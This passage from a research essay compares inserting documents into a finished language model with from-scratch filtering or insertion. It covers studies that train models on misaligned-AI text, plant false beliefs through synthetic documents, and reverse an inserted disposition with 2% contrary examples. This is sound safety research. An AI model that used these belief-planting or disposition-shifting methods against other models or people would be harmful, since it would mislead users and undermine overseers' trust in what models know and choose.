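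After post-training, the estimate had the wrong sign. The continuation with misaligned documents ended 11 points above the unfiltered model, which suggests that such text makes a finished assistant worse, but the model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended 8 points below it. The same reversal appeared under all four system prompts and on both sets of questions, so the wording of the prompt is unlikely to explain it. However, the result rests on one training run per condition. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour helps a model represent it clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. A model trained on the documents only at the end may not have formed the same representation.

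Recency explains at least some of the exaggeration. The influence of inserted material fades as training continues, and material added at the end has had the least time to fade. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saw this in a single from-scratch run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added a faint pattern of random noise to the model's input for some of the training text and later tested whether they could detect its influence. Patterns added later in training were easier to detect.

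New text can work better when it is placed before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* tests this by inserting 1.3 billion tokens of text, chosen to improve mathematics, at different points in the continued training of a 3.9-billion-parameter model. Placing the text halfway through worked slightly better than placing it at the end at every learning rate tested. At the highest learning rate, even well-placed text left the model worse at mathematics than it was before the continued training. The result of an insertion experiment therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the documents.

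Inserting documents into a finished model also measures the effect of resuming training. In *Where RL Breaks* (2026), researchers gave a one-billion-parameter model 35 million tokens of text aimed at its weaknesses, then measured its accuracy on school mathematics after reinforcement learning. When they added the text before midtraining, accuracy was 2.0 points higher than with a matched control text. When they added it to the finished base model, accuracy was 1.3 points higher than with no further training, but the control text produced nearly the same gain. Without the control, that gain would have looked like evidence that the targeted text helped. The natural control for an insertion experiment is to continue training on other text for the same length and at the same learning rate.

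### What early exposure adds

The timing of training matters even if two models appear to have learned the new material equally well. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text. For some models, pretraining also included up to one full pass of a music dataset. The team then trained all the models on the music data until they stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry.

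Before the chemistry stage, the models predicted music almost equally well, whether or not their pretraining data had included it. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. Results were similar when the team replaced music or chemistry with general instructions, and broadly similar in a one-billion-parameter model.

Early exposure could have helped only because the models saw more music data. To rule this out, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music data and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. The better timing depended on when the models were tested. Moving more of the data into pretraining made them worse at music right after the second stage, but better after the chemistry stage.

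Their explanation comes from a simplified network with two linear layers, in which the strength of each internal feature is the product of two weights, ab. The gradient on a is proportional to b, and the gradient on b is proportional to a, so a feature for which both are zero can never start growing. They divide the features into three groups:

- features that all the training stages use in the same way
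- shared features that different stages need to set differently
- specialised features that only the inserted material activates

The network develops the specialised features if pretraining includes some of the inserted material. Otherwise those features stay at zero, and the network can fit the material later only by changing the shared features. Training next on something else changes the shared features again, which undoes the learning. That training has no gradient along the specialised features, so it doesn't alter what the network stored there.

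This also helps explain why withholding documents erases so little. A model that sees a topic throughout pretraining has ample opportunity to develop specialised features for it. Training on filtered text leaves those features unchanged, just as training on the retained example left w₂ unchanged in the two-parameter model. Material inserted into a finished model probably depends more on weights that other text also uses, so further training on other text may erase it more easily.

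Real networks are less constrained than the theory implies, because no feature starts at exactly zero and Adam enlarges small gradients. A large pretrained model has also learned so many features that it may rarely need new ones. To learn about an invented virus, for instance, it can reuse most of what it learned about real ones. I therefore expect late insertion to imitate early insertion better the more the new material resembles the original training text.

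*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, supports this expectation. The company trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with or without a small share of specialised text, and then on the specialised text alone until this stopped helping. Early exposure lowered the final loss on unseen text of the same kind by 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The researchers attribute the smaller gain for chemistry to its closer resemblance to ordinary web text. The models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge in the second stage, and replay did not remove their advantage.

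Sam and colleagues found that the earlier they introduced refusals and annotated harmful text, the more easily a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful passages using the model's final-layer activity. As in their other results, the timing and amount of this data varied together.

The effects of early insertion also persisted in one later test by Tice and colleagues. After they fine-tuned post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models made misaligned choices about as often as before, regardless of what they had seen in pretraining.

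### Dispositions and facts

Most of these results concern dispositions, meaning which actions a model tends to choose. The unfiltered model in the study by Tice and colleagues could already read and compare both options, and it chose the misaligned one 45% of the time. A few hundred training steps only had to change which option it chose. When a model can already represent both options, changing its choice may take much less training than teaching it a body of facts. Continued training that cut misaligned choices to below 1% therefore doesn't show how quickly one could teach a model virology, let alone remove that knowledge.

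The model probably also still knew what a misaligned AI would do. A low rate of misaligned choices is more like suppressed behaviour than like the chance-level scores of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge from disposition by inventing a rulebook for assigning trading runs to ships' crews. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the rulebook and then on general instructions. They then trained it on 8,192 worked assignments in which the rulebook's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples did not show whether the choice depended on the rulebook or the price. When the rulebook's choice was later not the cheapest crew, the model followed the rulebook 90% of the time.

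They then replaced 164 of the worked assignments, or 2%, with ones that broke the rulebook to favour the cheapest crew. After this, the model followed the rulebook only 13% of the time, but it could still answer questions about the rules roughly as well as before, and its answers still expressed a preference for following them. A related model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the rulebook in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A small amount of later training can evidently reverse an inserted disposition while leaving the inserted facts in place, so the fading of dispositions after post-training is weak evidence that inserted facts would fade as quickly.

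Adding facts late in training has also worked well when tested directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took 24 false claims and, for each one, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, for example, used that temperature when writing oven software and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. When the claim was plausible, the models kept to it even when another model argued against it, and their internal activity on it resembled their activity on true statements.

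Inserting claims that contradicted basic knowledge worked less well. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Simple classifiers could also distinguish such claims from real knowledge using the model's internal activity. A model trained from scratch on text that had always given the inverse cube law would presumably have no older belief to return to. Adding documents to a finished model's training leaves the old knowledge in place, and imitates a from-scratch run less well the more firmly that knowledge was established.

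This limits the use of false documents as a substitute for filtering. A developer might try to cover up real virology with convincing errors, and Slocum and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues explored such documents. If well-established virology is as hard to override as the law of gravity, some prompts would still bring out the true version. Unlike a model trained from scratch on filtered data, which has not learned the right answers, the developer's model would also have been trained to give wrong ones.

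Recency can also distort tests of inserted facts. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained brought up the inserted claim in reply to unrelated questions unless the training mixture included ordinary web pages and each synthetic document began with a special marker. In a from-scratch run, the same documents would be a tiny part of the text and would probably not have that effect.

### Choosing an experiment

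Training a finished model on added documents is a good way to test whether a set of documents affects a base model and which of two sets has the larger effect. It can also show roughly how many documents are enough, though the number will often be too low for a from-scratch run. The documents should contain something the checkpoint does not already know, and the experiment needs a control in which the same checkpoint is trained further on other text. If the question is about the finished product, the test should come after post-training. Even then, the reversal with misaligned documents is a reason to check important results from scratch.

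Short continuations can also test whether different insertions interact. Before a larger experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training an existing checkpoint, once for each of ten planned changes to the data. They replaced about 1% of the text each time and measured whether the change affected the outcomes of the others. None did, so they made all ten changes in one from-scratch run on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the text in total. Several results matched those that earlier researchers had obtained in separate runs. Sharing a run tests every change from scratch with a fraction of the compute that separate runs would need. The method suits small changes best, because large ones could affect the whole model and therefore each other.

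Researchers could perhaps also filter out several small, unrelated topics in a single training run. With two or more such runs, each model could serve as the unfiltered control for topics removed only from another. Nobody has shown that this works, and closely related topics such as virology and genetics would be poor candidates.

Only a filtered from-scratch run can show what a model is like when it has never read about a topic. Such a run can show how much the model works out from related text, how well it tells apart things within the topic, how long it takes to learn the missing material and what else it loses because of the filter. Adding documents to a checkpoint that already knows the topic can't show any of this, because it all depends on the knowledge being absent.

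A developer can answer many questions about filtering with one filtered run by starting with the strictest filter and then adding documents back. For example, to find out whether keeping cell biology textbooks would restore much knowledge of virology, the developer can briefly continue training the filtered model on those textbooks, which tests the effect of adding them instead of withholding them. O'Brien and colleagues already ran an experiment of this kind when they fine-tuned filtered models on biology papers. Documents added late may have stronger immediate effects and weaker lasting ones than documents present throughout training, so the developer would still need a second from-scratch run to confirm the final choice of filter, but not one for every candidate.
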